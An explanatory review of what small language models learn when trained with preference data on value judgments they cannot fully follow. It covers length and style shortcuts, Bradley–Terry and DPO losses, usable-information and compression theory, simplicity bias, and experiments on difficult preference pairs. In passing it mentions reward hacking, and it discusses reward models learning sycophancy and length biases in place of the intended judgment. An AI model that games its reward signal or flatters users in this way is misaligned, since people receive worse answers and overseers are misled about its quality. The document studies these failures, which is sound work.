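# What small models learn when trained on value judgments beyond their capacity

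## When a value judgment is too subtle for the model that learns it

A language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, when it learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. Developers then train it further to make its answers useful and acceptable. Much of this later training uses comparisons, in which a person or another model reads two responses to the same request and marks one as better. Some comparisons are about correctness, while others are value judgments, which rate one response or action as better on grounds such as honesty, care or fairness.

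Small models, roughly those with half a billion to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), are often trained on value judgments from a teacher, which may be a much larger model or a person. When the teacher judges on grounds too subtle for the small model, or student, it is not obvious what the student learns. It may learn a simpler substitute, such as length, cautious wording or agreement with the user. But the same behaviour could arise because the substitute happened to work on the training data, even though the student could have learned better, or because the teacher itself relied on the substitute.

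Suppose a user asks what to do for a close friend who lost her mother two weeks ago, answers every message with "I'm fine, don't worry about me", and has just cancelled dinner for the third time. A 40-word reply suggests giving her time, telling her the user is available, and mentioning grief counselling. A 110-word reply explains that she may be cancelling because she is afraid of being a burden, advises against asking her to pick a new date, and suggests a message that needs no answer and a meal left at the door. A strong model prefers the longer reply for its attention to the friend's state of mind. Developers want judgments of this kind. Anthropic's January 2026 announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, lists "balancing honesty with compassion" among the tradeoffs on which the company gives its model advice.

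A student that had learned only "the longer reply is better" would give the same verdict, as would one that counted the word "may". Researchers can test for the length rule by padding the 40-word reply with stock condolences until it reaches 150 words. The padded and unpadded versions form a counterfactual pair, two responses that differ in only one feature. The teacher should still prefer the 110-word reply to the padded one, but a student using the length rule would choose the padded one.

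Length is hard to condemn outright, because attention to someone's situation takes words. *BA-DPO* (2026), which proposes a correction for such biases, points out that length has no natural target, since the longer answer is sometimes better.

### How a verdict becomes a training signal

The two replies and the verdict together make a preference pair: one prompt, one chosen response, one rejected response. The standard way to learn from such pairs goes back to a 1952 model of paired comparisons by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. It assumes that every response has a score r, and that the chance of preferring response a to response b depends only on the difference between their scores:

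P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of one point gives 0.73, and a lead of two points gives 0.88. A reward model is a network that computes the score r. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual way to build one, which is to add a final layer that outputs a single number to a language model that can already follow instructions, then train the whole network to minimise −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all the pairs. Only differences between scores matter, because adding any constant to all the scores for one prompt leaves the fit unchanged (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023, *Helping or Herding?*).

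A reward model that only awards 0.03 points per word scores the two replies 1.2 and 3.3, and gives the teacher's verdict a probability of 0.89. Its loss on the pair is 0.12, against 0.69 for a model that gives both orders equal probability. Training adjusts the network on each pair in proportion to the probability it gives to the wrong order, which has dropped from 0.5 to 0.11. The length rule has therefore removed most of the training signal that this pair could have provided for learning the real reason.

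In the older pipeline, developers use the finished reward model to train a policy, the model that writes the responses. Reinforcement learning pushes the policy towards high scores, with a penalty for drifting from a reference model, usually the policy's own starting point. Direct preference optimization, or DPO, does without the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the policy that would solve the penalised problem exactly, which multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by e^(r/β) and rescales. Solving that expression for r gives the reward as β times the log of the ratio between the policy's probability and the reference model's, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when one score is subtracted from another, which leaves a loss with nothing in it but the two models' probabilities:

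loss = −log σ( β log[π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)] − β log[π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)] )

Here π is the policy, π_ref is the reference model, and β sets the strength of the penalty for drifting from the reference model. DPO makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely, relative to the reference model, and it gives the most weight to pairs that the policy still orders wrongly. DPO is still used for small models. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), from a Japanese project, describes applying it to an 8-billion-parameter model. *Ministral 3* (2026), Mistral AI's report on models of 3, 8 and 14 billion parameters, describes an online variant in which the student writes two candidate responses and a separate reward model ranks them.

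Most of the verdicts in such pipelines come from models. Training a student on a teacher's outputs, probabilities or verdicts is called distillation, and the Tülu 3 recipe distills verdicts. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng et al., 2025) reports that the recipe uses GPT-4o to score several responses to each of 271,000 prompts, pairs the top-scoring response as chosen with a lower-scoring one as rejected, and trains an 8-billion-parameter student on these pairs with DPO. The scoring alone costs about $10,000.

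Some cheaper methods label preference pairs without a judge comparing the responses. For *Olmo 3* (2025), a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, developers made many pairs by taking the chosen response from a 32-billion-parameter model and the rejected one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* that preference distillation commonly uses the teacher's response as the preferred one and the student's own as the rejected one. The label then shows only which model wrote the response, so any consistent difference in style between the two models predicts it. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, call such differences spurious features, as opposed to the features a policy should learn.

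Whichever method developers use, the label carries at most one bit. The data omits the teacher's reason, that the friend may fear being a burden, but keeps any regular error in the teacher's verdicts. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) warns that a reward signal built on AI feedback inherits the supervising model's blind spots and linguistic biases.

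### Three senses of "beyond capacity"

It is easy to say that a judgment exceeds a small model's capacity, and the phrase covers at least three situations with different remedies.

The model may be unable to represent the rule, meaning that no setting of its parameters would compute it. For example, a scorer whose only input is a word count can never track a friend's state of mind, however many pairs it trains on. It is very hard to show that a network with billions of parameters has this kind of limit. A failed training run is not enough, because training might have missed a setting that works. The best available evidence would be that the model still fails when trained on abundant, clean data that no substitute rule fits, while a larger model trained on the same data succeeds.

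The model may also be able to represent the rule but unable to learn it from the training pairs it has. The remedy is more pairs, or better-chosen ones, without changing the model's size. How many pairs it needs depends on how long a description the rule requires and how much of the relevant information that model can extract from text.

The model may also lack knowledge that the rule needs. Jewish custom is against bringing flowers to a house of mourning, and a student model that doesn't know this will misjudge a reply that suggests them, even if it understands kindness well enough. *Ministral 3* gives an idea of how quickly such knowledge is lost as models shrink. Its models descend from a 24-billion-parameter parent through repeated pruning and retraining. On TriviaQA, a test of general factual knowledge, the parent scored 79.3, and the 14-, 8- and 3-billion-parameter versions scored 74.9,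 68.1 and 59.2. On a mathematics benchmark, the smallest version did slightly better than the parent, 60.1 against 55.8. The smaller versions had extra training, so size alone doesn't explain these results, but this family lost factual knowledge well before mathematical skill. To test for missing knowledge, one can add the fact to the prompt and see whether the verdict changes.

### Shortcut learning

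The length rule is an example of a shortcut. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines shortcuts as "decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer" to harder conditions, such as the real world. In its toy example, a small network learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network does very well on new pictures with the same layout, but does no better than guessing when the shapes move, because it had learned their location.

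At least three rules fit those training pictures: shape, location, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Geirhos and colleagues stress that the network could not have inferred from the data which rule its makers intended. The definition of a shortcut therefore doesn't depend on the network's size. A network with ample capacity will also take a shortcut if the shortcut fits the data as well as the intended rule does, so learning one doesn't show that a network was too small.

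How much a model could gain by favoring longer responses also varies a good deal between datasets. In a fifth of the GPT-judged pairs behind *Olmo 3*, before filtering, the chosen response was at least 538 tokens (word pieces) longer, and the developers capped the difference at 100 tokens for chat data. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) examines a dataset in which chosen replies average 956 characters and rejected ones 940, so a length rule would gain almost nothing. A longer chosen reply is not harmful in itself. In *DynaCF*, a method for training reward models, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) count it as harmless if the model's preference stays stable once the surface difference is gone.

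### Five possible outcomes

A student trained on judgments it cannot fully follow could end up in any of these states, or a mixture of them.

| Outcome | Accuracy on new pairs from the same source | Observation that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| A shortcut replaces the judgment | Above 50% | Accuracy falls below 50% on pairs where the cue favours the worse reply |
| The student stays near chance | About 50% | Accuracy is about 50% on every subset, training pairs included |
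| The student memorises pairs | About 50% | Accuracy is near 100% on the training pairs only |
| The student learns part of the judgment | Above 50% | Accuracy stays above 50% when the two replies match on the cue |
| The student copies a bias of the teacher | Above 50% | The teacher's own verdict flips when only the cue changes, and the student's flips with it |

The middle column reveals memorising and guessing but doesn't help with the other cases. If the better reply is also the longer one in 70 of every 100 pairs, a student that follows length alone scores 70% on new pairs. A student that ignores length, has learned part of the judgment and errs at random on 30 of every 100 pairs also scores 70%. The two students differ on the 30 pairs in which the shorter reply is better, where the first gets none right and the second still gets 70% right. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) calls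 this problem an underspecification gap, which is the difference between the information in a dataset and the information a model needs to perform as its makers want.

The same thing happens with real data. In *Style over Substance*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) audited a benchmark in which people chose the better of two descriptions of the emotions in a video. A simple statistical model given only the descriptions' lengths and the names of the systems that wrote them scored 65.8 on a measure where guessing gives about 50. A 7-billion-parameter judge model given the video and its sound scored 66.8. On the 552 pairs where the human verdict went against the usual record of the system that wrote the description, the trained judges scored between 20 and 42. Some of that drop is probably noise, since each verdict came from a single annotator and even a perfect judge would disagree with the mistaken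 ones. But when Yang and colleagues forced one part of a text judge to ignore length and authorship, that part scored 50.5. They caution that the procedure may also have removed information about real quality that was correlated with style.

It is harder to tell when a model has learned a mixture of the judgment and a shortcut. Liu and colleagues trained ordinary Bradley–Terry reward models of 4 and 8 billion parameters and tested them on a public benchmark. The smaller model got 91.3% of the easy pairs right and 41.3% of the hard pairs, where surface cues tend to mislead. The larger got 90.3% and 49.8%. A model that only guessed would have scored about 50% on the easy pairs too, and one that used only a style rule should have failed nearly all the hard pairs if they simply reverse the cue. Both models seem to have learned part of the judgment and a shortcut, with the smaller one relying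 more on the shortcut. *Olmo 3* similarly reports that models often learn the length bias in addition to the quality signal.

Models with similar accuracy can still have learned different things. Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, varying only the random seeds. On two preference tasks, accuracy varied by less than one percentage point among models of the same size. Yet at every size, two models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time when each picked the best of 16 responses. Near-ties could explain some of this disagreement, but not why models from other pretraining runs scored the chosen responses markedly lower than the model that chose them did.

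A bias copied from the teacher is the hardest outcome to detect with held-out accuracy, because copying it raises agreement with the teacher's labels. Detecting it requires verdicts from a judge other than the teacher, or testing the teacher directly on a counterfactual pair. The student may also have had the bias before this training. Yang and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter model that had seen none of the benchmark's labels. On pairs where the human verdict contradicted the writing system's usual record, the model's verdict matched the record 64% of the time.

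## What theory predicts when the intended rule is costly to learn

Suppose someone encrypts the two replies about the grieving friend before training a student on them. In Shannon's information theory, the encrypted replies contain as much information about the teacher's verdict as the plain ones, because an observer with unlimited computing power could decrypt them. A small language model could not decrypt them and would have to guess the verdict. But if the encryption left the lengths of the replies visible, the model could still learn that longer replies tend to win.

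### Information that a particular model can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, use encrypted messages to motivate a measure of information that depends on the observer. Let V be a family of models, such as every possible setting of the parameters in one small network. X is the prompt with its two replies, and Y is the verdict. Each model gives the actual verdict some probability p, and the family's remaining uncertainty, H, is the lowest average of −log₂ p that any of its members achieves. Usable information is the drop in this uncertainty when the models can see X:

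I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

If the better reply comes first half the time, a model that can't see the replies has one bit of uncertainty per verdict. A judge that is always right and fully confident removes the whole bit. A rule that is right 65% of the time and assigns 65% probability to each verdict removes only 0.066 bits, while one with 95% accuracy and matching confidence removes 0.714 bits.

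When V contains every possible function, the measure equals Shannon's. When V is any narrower family, processing the input, for example by decrypting it, can create usable information, which Shannon's theory rules out. A note explaining that the friend may fear being a burden could likewise add a good deal of usable information for a small student, even if it adds none for an observer who would have worked that out anyway.

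The definition refers to the best model in the family, but researchers can only measure the model that training found. A low estimate can therefore mean that no parameter setting would extract the information, or only that training found a poor one. Xu and colleagues bound the estimation error, and their bounds tighten with more data and loosen as the family becomes more complex.

Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2022), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, extended the measure to single examples. They fine-tune one copy of a model, g′, on the inputs and labels, and another copy, g, on the labels with blank inputs. The score of a new example is

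PVI(x → y) = −log₂ g[blank](y) + log₂ g′[x](y)

For a student that follows length with 65% confidence, a pair scores +0.38 bits when the longer reply is better and −0.51 when it is worse. The average over 65 pairs of the first kind and 35 of the second is again 0.066. A negative score means the model would have done better without looking at the replies. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that some of the lowest-scoring sentences in a dataset of grammaticality judgments had wrong labels, so a low score alone doesn't show whether a judgment is too subtle for the model or mistaken.

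### How much of a verdict length carries

*Data Checklist* (Zhang, Behzad and colleagues, 2024) applied these measures to preference data using T5-base, a language model with well under a billion parameters. One dataset held 385,000 preferences between Reddit comments, inferred from upvotes. The full text gave the model 0.117 bits per verdict, about what a rule with 70% accuracy would give. The difference in length between the two comments alone gave 0.066 bits, which corresponds to 65% accuracy.

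So length supplied more than half of the information this model could use, and the text added another 0.069 bits once the model knew the length difference. The two parts sum to more than 0.117 bits, probably because T5-base uses a stated length difference more easily than it counts words, and because each figure is an estimate from a separate training run. Zhang and colleagues also repeated the shorter comment until the two were equally long, which left 0.031 bits. Even that may include some length information, since the repetition shows which comment was shorter.

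Other datasets reward length to different degrees. In the helpfulness part of Anthropic's preference data, length alone gave 0.037 bits, equivalent to about 61% accuracy. *Preference learning in shades of gray* covers a broader sample of Anthropic's data, in which chosen and rejected replies are almost equally long on average, perhaps because the harmlessness comparisons offset a preference for longer replies in the rest. Sentiment and politeness also have little influence on their own in that sample. In MultiPref, a set of human judgments that *BA-DPO* analyses, one reply was at least one and a half times as long as the other in 58.7% of judgments, and the longer one won 73% of those. A student that followed length in those judgments and guessed in the others would be right about 63% of the time.

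These figures don't show whether length is a shortcut or a sign of real quality, because usable information includes both. Zhang and colleagues removed every Reddit pair in which one comment was more than twice as long as the other, then used DPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model on the rest. This cut the model's average response from 108.8 words to 56.6 but hardly changed its accuracy on the test pairs. The model was the same size in both runs, so its long answers came from the data.

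The measure also depends on the student. T5-base extracted only 0.0247 bits from UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 made the judgments. That is less than it got from length alone in the Reddit data. After DPO on UltraFeedback, the 7-billion-parameter model ordered 72% of test pairs correctly. The two figures are only roughly comparable because they come from different kinds of training, but they suggest that a larger model can learn much of what T5-base missed.

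### When the intended rule pays for itself

Usable information describes the best a family of models could do. It does not say which rule a student will have picked up after 10,000 pairs. For that, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as compression. Imagine a sender who must transmit N verdicts to a receiver who already has the replies. The sender can first describe a rule that predicts the verdicts, then spend a few more bits on each verdict to correct the rule's errors. The total cost is

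total bits = L(rule) + N × (average bits per verdict, given the rule)

where L(rule) is the length of the rule's description. Marty and colleagues subtract the bits per verdict that no rule could save, which leaves N times the *excess* bits. That amount is the same for every rule, so subtracting it doesn't affect which one is cheapest.

The length rule is short but leaves many errors to correct. The intended rule, which tracks the friend's state of mind, takes far longer to describe and leaves few. With a handful of pairs the description dominates the bill and the length rule is cheaper. As pairs accumulate, the corrections dominate, and the intended rule becomes cheaper once N passes

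N* = (L_intended − L_length) / (b_length − b_intended)

where b is the average number of bits per verdict. If the length rule is right 65% of the time, it needs 0.934 bits per verdict. An intended rule that is right 95% of the time needs 0.286. Each pair therefore saves 0.648 bits, and if the intended rule costs 50,000 bits more to describe, it pays for itself only after about 77,000 pairs.

The figure of 50,000 bits is invented, but it stands for something measurable. Marty and colleagues estimate a rule's description length from how slowly a network learns it. They add up, example by example, how far the network's loss exceeds its final loss. If a student's loss averaged half a bit above its final value over the first 100,000 pairs, those pairs would add 50,000 bits to the estimate.

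Changing the assumptions moves the crossover a long way:

| Accuracy of the shortcut | Accuracy of the intended rule | Extra description cost | Pairs needed before the intended rule is cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 95% | 50,000 bits | 77,000 |
| 65% | 95% | 10,000 bits | 15,000 |
| 90% | 95% | 50,000 bits | 274,000 |
| 65% | 75% | 50,000 bits | 407,000 |
| 50% (no shortcut) | 95% | 50,000 bits | 70,000 |

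A model can rely for a very long time on a shortcut that is nearly as accurate as the intended rule, and it never replaces one that is always right. A difference in style might be such a shortcut if one fixed model writes all the chosen replies and another writes all the rejected ones. Noisy labels also delay learning of the intended rule. If the teacher's verdicts match the rule only three times in four, the rule improves prediction only slightly on each pair, and the model needs more than 400,000 pairs to learn it.

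In the last row, balancing the data so that length predicts nothing lowers the crossover only from 77,000 pairs to 70,000. With 60,000 balanced pairs, the theory predicts that the student will guess, so removing a weak shortcut would eliminate its length bias without teaching it the intended rule.

This all assumes that the student can represent the intended rule. If it cannot, more data will only make it converge more firmly on the best substitute it can represent. Missing knowledge is a milder obstacle. It increases the description length because the student must learn the facts along with the rule, and verdicts teach facts slowly, since each carries at most one bit. Pretraining reduces the description length, as Marty and colleagues point out, because a pretrained network already contains much of the structure that the rule needs. A large model might therefore learn the intended rule from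 20,000 pairs while a small one needs 200,000, even though both can represent it.

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, build the limit on computation into the compression account itself. They consider only programs that finish within a time limit T, and take the program P* that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

where |P| is the program's length in bits and the second term is the average cost of encoding the data with it. They call the length of P* the *epiplexity* of the data, meaning the structure that an observer with that much computing time can learn. Whatever P* fails to predict is noise to that observer. The output of a secure pseudorandom number generator is an extreme case: a short program produces it, yet an observer limited to polynomial time finds almost no structure in it. A teacher's subtle verdicts could look similar to a weak enough student, which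 would learn what length predicts and treat the rest as coin tosses. Epiplexity measures only how much structure there is to learn, so a student that absorbed the teacher's verbal habits would add to it too.

### A test with coloured digits

Marty and colleagues tested the crossover on images of handwritten digits. They trained a small network, with two hidden layers of 256 units, to classify whether each digit was below 5. The digit's shape determined the answer. Its colour, red or green, was easier to learn, and in one experiment it matched the answer 75% of the time. To measure how hard each rule was to learn, the researchers trained networks on images in which they had shuffled every feature except the one that rule used. They then trained new networks on ordinary images, using training sets of many sizes, and recorded the size at which shape overtook colour as the main influence on the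 answers.

The networks relied on colour when data was scarce and on shape when it was plentiful. When colour was a less reliable clue, they switched to shape with less data. Across all variants of the experiment, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976, though the networks switched gradually, whereas the theory predicts a sharp jump. This is strong evidence that the switch can be predicted from how accurate each rule is and how hard it is to learn. But the difficulty was measured by training the same kind of network on the same kind of image, so the test offers no way to work out a rule's difficulty without first training networks to learn it.

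A second version of the task shows that simply adding data can be counterproductive. In this version, 15% of the labels contradicted the digit's shape, and each image also carried one of a hundred random pixel patterns, which indicated how to read the colour. A network that memorised the patterns could predict even the wrong labels. The networks relied on shape when trained on moderate amounts of data, but switched to the patterns when given more.

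Preference data from a biased teacher have much the same structure, because the rule that best predicts the labels includes the teacher's systematic errors. By the same reasoning, a student trained on more and more of these preference pairs could first judge responses by length, then learn a reasonable approximation of the intended judgment, and finally reproduce the teacher's bias accurately.

### Why a network may ignore a rule it could learn

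The compression account describes an ideal learner. Real networks learn by gradient descent, which adjusts the parameters in small steps to reduce the loss and has a *simplicity bias*, a tendency to find simple solutions first. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) showed how strong this bias can be. In one of the paper's artificial datasets, a single cut along one coordinate separated the two classes with 95% accuracy. Each of the other coordinates predicted the class perfectly, but the classes alternated across seven bands, so a network needed six cuts to use it.

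Networks of six different sizes all reached about 95% accuracy on new data. Their accuracy fell to 50% when the researchers scrambled the simple coordinate, but did not change when they scrambled all the others. Yet networks trained on the same number of examples without the simple coordinate learned the banded coordinates and scored 100%. The original networks therefore had the capacity and data to learn the better rule, but the presence of a simpler, slightly less accurate rule prevented them from learning it.

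The networks were right on 98% to nearly 100% of their training examples, above the 95% they could have reached using the simple coordinate alone, so they had apparently memorised many of the exceptions. A student judge could similarly follow length in general while memorising the training pairs in which the shorter reply won.

Description length can at least partly explain this result. The simple coordinate decided 90% of the examples and was useless for the remaining 10%, which leaves an average of 0.1 bits per label. Suppose a banded rule takes C bits to describe. When it is the only rule available, it saves one bit per label compared with guessing, so learning it shortens the total description after about C examples. When the simple coordinate is also available, the banded rule saves only 0.1 bits per label, so this takes about 10C examples. Between C and 10C examples, an ideal learner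 would show the same pattern, learning the banded rule when it is alone and ignoring it when the simple coordinate is present. In another of Shah and colleagues' experiments, each image joined a simple handwritten digit to a photograph of a car or truck, and the digit perfectly predicted the label. Several large image networks used only the digit, although one of them could classify the photographs alone with 95.4% accuracy.

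In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) separate two properties that description length combines. *Predictivity* is how reliably a feature indicates the label, and *availability* is how easily a network can extract it from the input. They generated data with two features and set both properties independently, raising a feature's availability by amplifying its signal. Because the features were correlated, even an optimal classifier would rely partly on the less predictive one, so they measured how far each network's reliance on that feature exceeded the optimal classifier's.

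When a feature was amplified enough, networks preferred it to a more predictive one. In photographs of birds against land or water, a standard image network also relied on the background more than its predictive value justified. Shrinking the background or removing its colour made the network better at recognising the bird. Length is plausibly available in the same sense, because every additional word adds to the signal, while the sign that the friend fears being a burden may appear in only one sentence.

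Hermann and colleagues' results suggest that making a network bigger does not in itself protect it from learning shortcuts. Networks without nonlinear units showed little shortcut bias, but adding a single nonlinear layer produced it, and deeper networks had more of it. They also proved, for an approximation of a two-layer network, that when two features are equally predictive, the network favours the more available one. If larger language models do rely less on shortcuts, it is more likely because pretraining has made the intended feature more available to them.

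Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, explain the preference through the speed of learning. In a mathematical approximation that holds for very wide networks, the error divides into independent components, each of which shrinks at its own rate:

error_i(t) = error_i(0) × e^(−ηλ_i t)

Here t is training time, η is the step size, and λ_i depends on the network and the data. Features that dominate most of the training examples have a large λ. If a shortcut's λ is ten times that of the intended feature, 63% of the intended feature's error remains when training has removed 99% of the shortcut's error.

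Lim and colleagues show that in linear networks the shortcut keeps the greater influence even after training has converged, because examples that share a feature vary among themselves. In experiments on real images with more complex networks, shortcut features were again less predictive and more available than the intended ones.

### Evidence from language models

Most language models are trained on value judgments only after pretraining, so what they learn from those judgments depends on how available each feature is by then. *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) proposes that whether a fine-tuned model uses a feature depends on how easily a simple classifier can read the feature from the pretrained model and how strongly the fine-tuning data favor it over rival features.

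*Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (Cruz, Pona and colleagues, 2023) tested the proposal in a setting closer to preference training. The researchers trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to continue film reviews, and a second model scored how positive each continuation was. GPT-2 earned reward for a positive continuation if the prompt contained a target feature and for a negative one if it did not. In one task, the target feature was a rating above 6 out of 10, which usually appeared with a spurious feature, the word "review" in front of the rating. The researchers varied the share of training prompts that contained the spurious feature without the target.

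The easier the target was to extract, the fewer such counterexamples GPT-2 needed. It needed none for the easiest target, but for three harder ones, counterexamples had to make up 1%, 5% and 50% of the training prompts before it stopped relying on the spurious feature. Even then, it had not always learned the target. Results were mixed on prompts that contained the target alone, a combination missing from the training data, and for the hardest target GPT-2 seemed to treat the target as always absent. Cruz and colleagues report similar results for a larger GPT-2, but they discarded runs in which training had failed to produce a good policy.

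In real preference data where the longer response is preferred 65% of the time, 35 of every 100 pairs contradict the length rule, far more counterexamples than GPT-2 needed to learn any target except the hardest. If a student model still follows length, either the intended judgment is hard for it to extract or the labels are too noisy for learning that judgment to help much. The comparison is loose because the target in the GPT-2 experiments determined the reward exactly, which no value judgment does.

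*Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) adds support by deriving a simplicity bias for transformers, the type of network behind current language models. It also describes how to find the affected examples by briefly training a small model on the data. Examples whose loss drops early probably contain an easy feature, such as a stock phrase or a stylistic cue.

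Some suspected substitutes are simpler than others. *One Bias After Another* (2026), a study of reward models, classes length as a low-complexity bias, which a single direction in the model's internal activations can capture. It classes sycophancy as a high-complexity bias, which depends on context and is harder to remove using such a direction. If biases that are easier to remove are also easier to learn, a small student should fall back on length sooner than on agreement with the user. But that is an extra assumption, and crude signs of agreement, such as opening with "You're right", may be as easy to detect as length.

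### Where the predictions run out

The theory predicts that a student will learn a substitute for the intended rule only if some feature that is easier to learn correlates with the label. If cautious replies are preferred exactly as often as they are rejected, favouring caution doesn't help the student fit the labels, no matter how far the real judgment is beyond its capacity. The student should then guess or memorise its training pairs. If it still prefers cautious replies, it must have acquired that preference elsewhere, perhaps in pretraining.

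Most of the evidence also comes from artificial data or small image tasks rather than from language models trained on value judgments. Marty and colleagues chose small networks because estimating a single description length means retraining a network at many dataset sizes, which would take a great deal of computation for a language model. Their candidate rules also rely on entirely separate features, whereas a considerate reply tends also to be longer, more cautious and better judged, and a student model can combine these cues in any proportion.

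The largest gap is that none of these works estimates the description length of a value judgment for a language model of any size. Without that estimate, the theory can predict which way the crossover moves when labels become noisier or a shortcut becomes stronger, but not whether a 3-billion-parameter student needs ten thousand or ten million pairs to learn to recognise tact.

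## Experiments that vary model size or the difficulty of the judgments

Researchers can test which value judgments a model can learn without knowing the description length of a value such as tact. They can train models of several sizes on the same judgments and see which ones learn them, or keep the model fixed and vary the difficulty of the training pairs. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) did both in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*. They concluded that some preference pairs exceed a model's capacity, that training on these pairs makes the model worse, and that larger models can use more of the difficult pairs.

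### Measuring the difficulty of a preference pair

A policy trained with DPO implicitly scores each response by how much more likely it makes that response than the reference model does. The *implicit reward gap* is the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's. A positive gap means the policy orders the pair correctly.

Gao and colleagues first measured difficulty by a pair's *learned step*, the earliest training step after which the gap stays above 0.4. At that gap, the policy gives about 60% probability to the correct order. They computed learned steps only for pairs outside the training set, so the result wouldn't depend on when the policy saw a pair. The test used 300 pairs from UltraFeedback, the dataset judged by GPT-4, and four models of 2 to 9 billion parameters, each trained on ten different samples of the data. The models learned the pairs in much the same order every time.

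Checking the gap after every update takes a lot of compute, so for whole datasets the researchers used *validation loss*, the ordinary DPO loss on pairs the model was not trained on. It is low for a pair with a large positive gap and high for one that the model orders wrongly. The researchers split the data in half, trained a model on each half, and evaluated each model on the other half. They did this for three random splits, training six models in all, and averaged the three losses for each pair. The correlation between validation loss and learned step was above 0.92 for each of the four models.

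The stable order shows that difficulty depends on the pair rather than on luck in training, but it does not show what makes a pair difficult. If every model learns early that long replies usually win, every model will be slow to learn the pairs in which the short reply wins. Every model will also be slow to learn mislabelled pairs. The per-example information score of Ethayarajh and colleagues does not show why a pair is difficult either.

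### The case that difficult pairs do harm

The main experiment used four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and two datasets, UltraFeedback and a smaller, cleaner set of about 7,000 pairs. Gao and colleagues trained the models on all the pairs in random order, on all the pairs from easiest to hardest, or on only the easiest 50% or 60% in random order. A reward model called ArmoRM then compared the trained models' answers to 805 prompts with those of GPT-4 Turbo.

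All four models did better on both datasets when they trained only on the easier pairs. On UltraFeedback, including the difficult pairs lowered the win rate by 9.4% overall. Shuffling the easy pairs worked about as well as sorting them, so the benefit came from leaving out the difficult pairs rather than from the order of training.

The researchers then tested three other explanations, using one 7-billion-parameter model and the smaller dataset. To test for wrong labels, they reversed the verdicts on the hardest 40% of pairs, and performance still fell. This makes it unlikely that most of those verdicts were wrong, but a sizeable minority could have been. If 12 of every 40 hard pairs were mislabelled, reversing all 40 would correct 12 labels and spoil 28. A more targeted test on UltraFeedback used ArmoRM to flag suspicious verdicts and reversed only those, which raised one model's win rate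 from 12.5% to 13.1%. This small gain is evidence against mislabelling as the main cause, provided that ArmoRM can detect the errors.

The second explanation was distribution shift. A model that sees only difficult pairs late in training might forget what it learned from the easy ones, but mixing randomly drawn pairs into every batch did not help. The third explanation was a poorly chosen learning rate, but changing the rate neither prevented nor delayed the decline. This result also makes it less likely that the models had trained for too long.

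To test the role of capacity, Gao and colleagues trained three sizes of the Qwen 2.5 model on the smaller dataset, from the easiest pairs to the hardest. They ran each size ten times, fitted a parabola to ArmoRM's scores, and took the parabola's peak as the best share of the data to use. The peak was at 64% of the data for the 3-billion-parameter model, 71% for the 7-billion and 81% for the 14-billion.

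The shift in the peak with model size is the paper's best evidence for a capacity limit. If mislabelled pairs did all the harm and harmed every model equally, the peak should have stayed in the same place. But larger models may tolerate wrong labels better, which could also explain the shift.

The ranking may also depend on model size. Larger models should rank more of the good pairs as easy, which would leave the bad ones more concentrated at the end of the sequence. The peak would then come later even if the same pairs harmed every model. Gao and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on pairs in the order set by 3-billion-parameter models, and it did slightly worse than with its own order, as either explanation predicts.

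### What the difficult pairs look like

An appendix to the paper lists nine pairs from the smaller dataset, ranked by their validation loss for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. In the three easiest, the chosen reply is a plain answer and the rejected one is full of giggling and bouncing. One prompt is to judge whether two questions about the pH of rainwater mean the same thing. The chosen reply is a yes with an explanation, while the rejected one contains giggling and a description of pH as a number for how yucky or yummy something is. A model that had only learned to penalise the word "giggle" would get all three pairs right.

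The next three pairs come from around the 60th percentile of difficulty, where performance starts to decline. The tasks are adding two large numbers, solving a small logic problem about cheerleaders, and translating from Japanese into Filipino. Gao and colleagues consider these verdicts correct but think the tasks are hard for this model. These are plausible examples of judgments beyond a model's capacity, in the sense that the model lacks the necessary skill or knowledge, but none of them is about honesty, care or fairness.

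The researchers describe the hardest pairs as "likely mislabeled", unusual in style or conceptually complex. One prompt asks whether a sentence about paying for World Cup tickets follows from a short text. The rejected reply is "Yes.", while the chosen reply opens with "Oh my gosh!" and explains that a passport is a special book.

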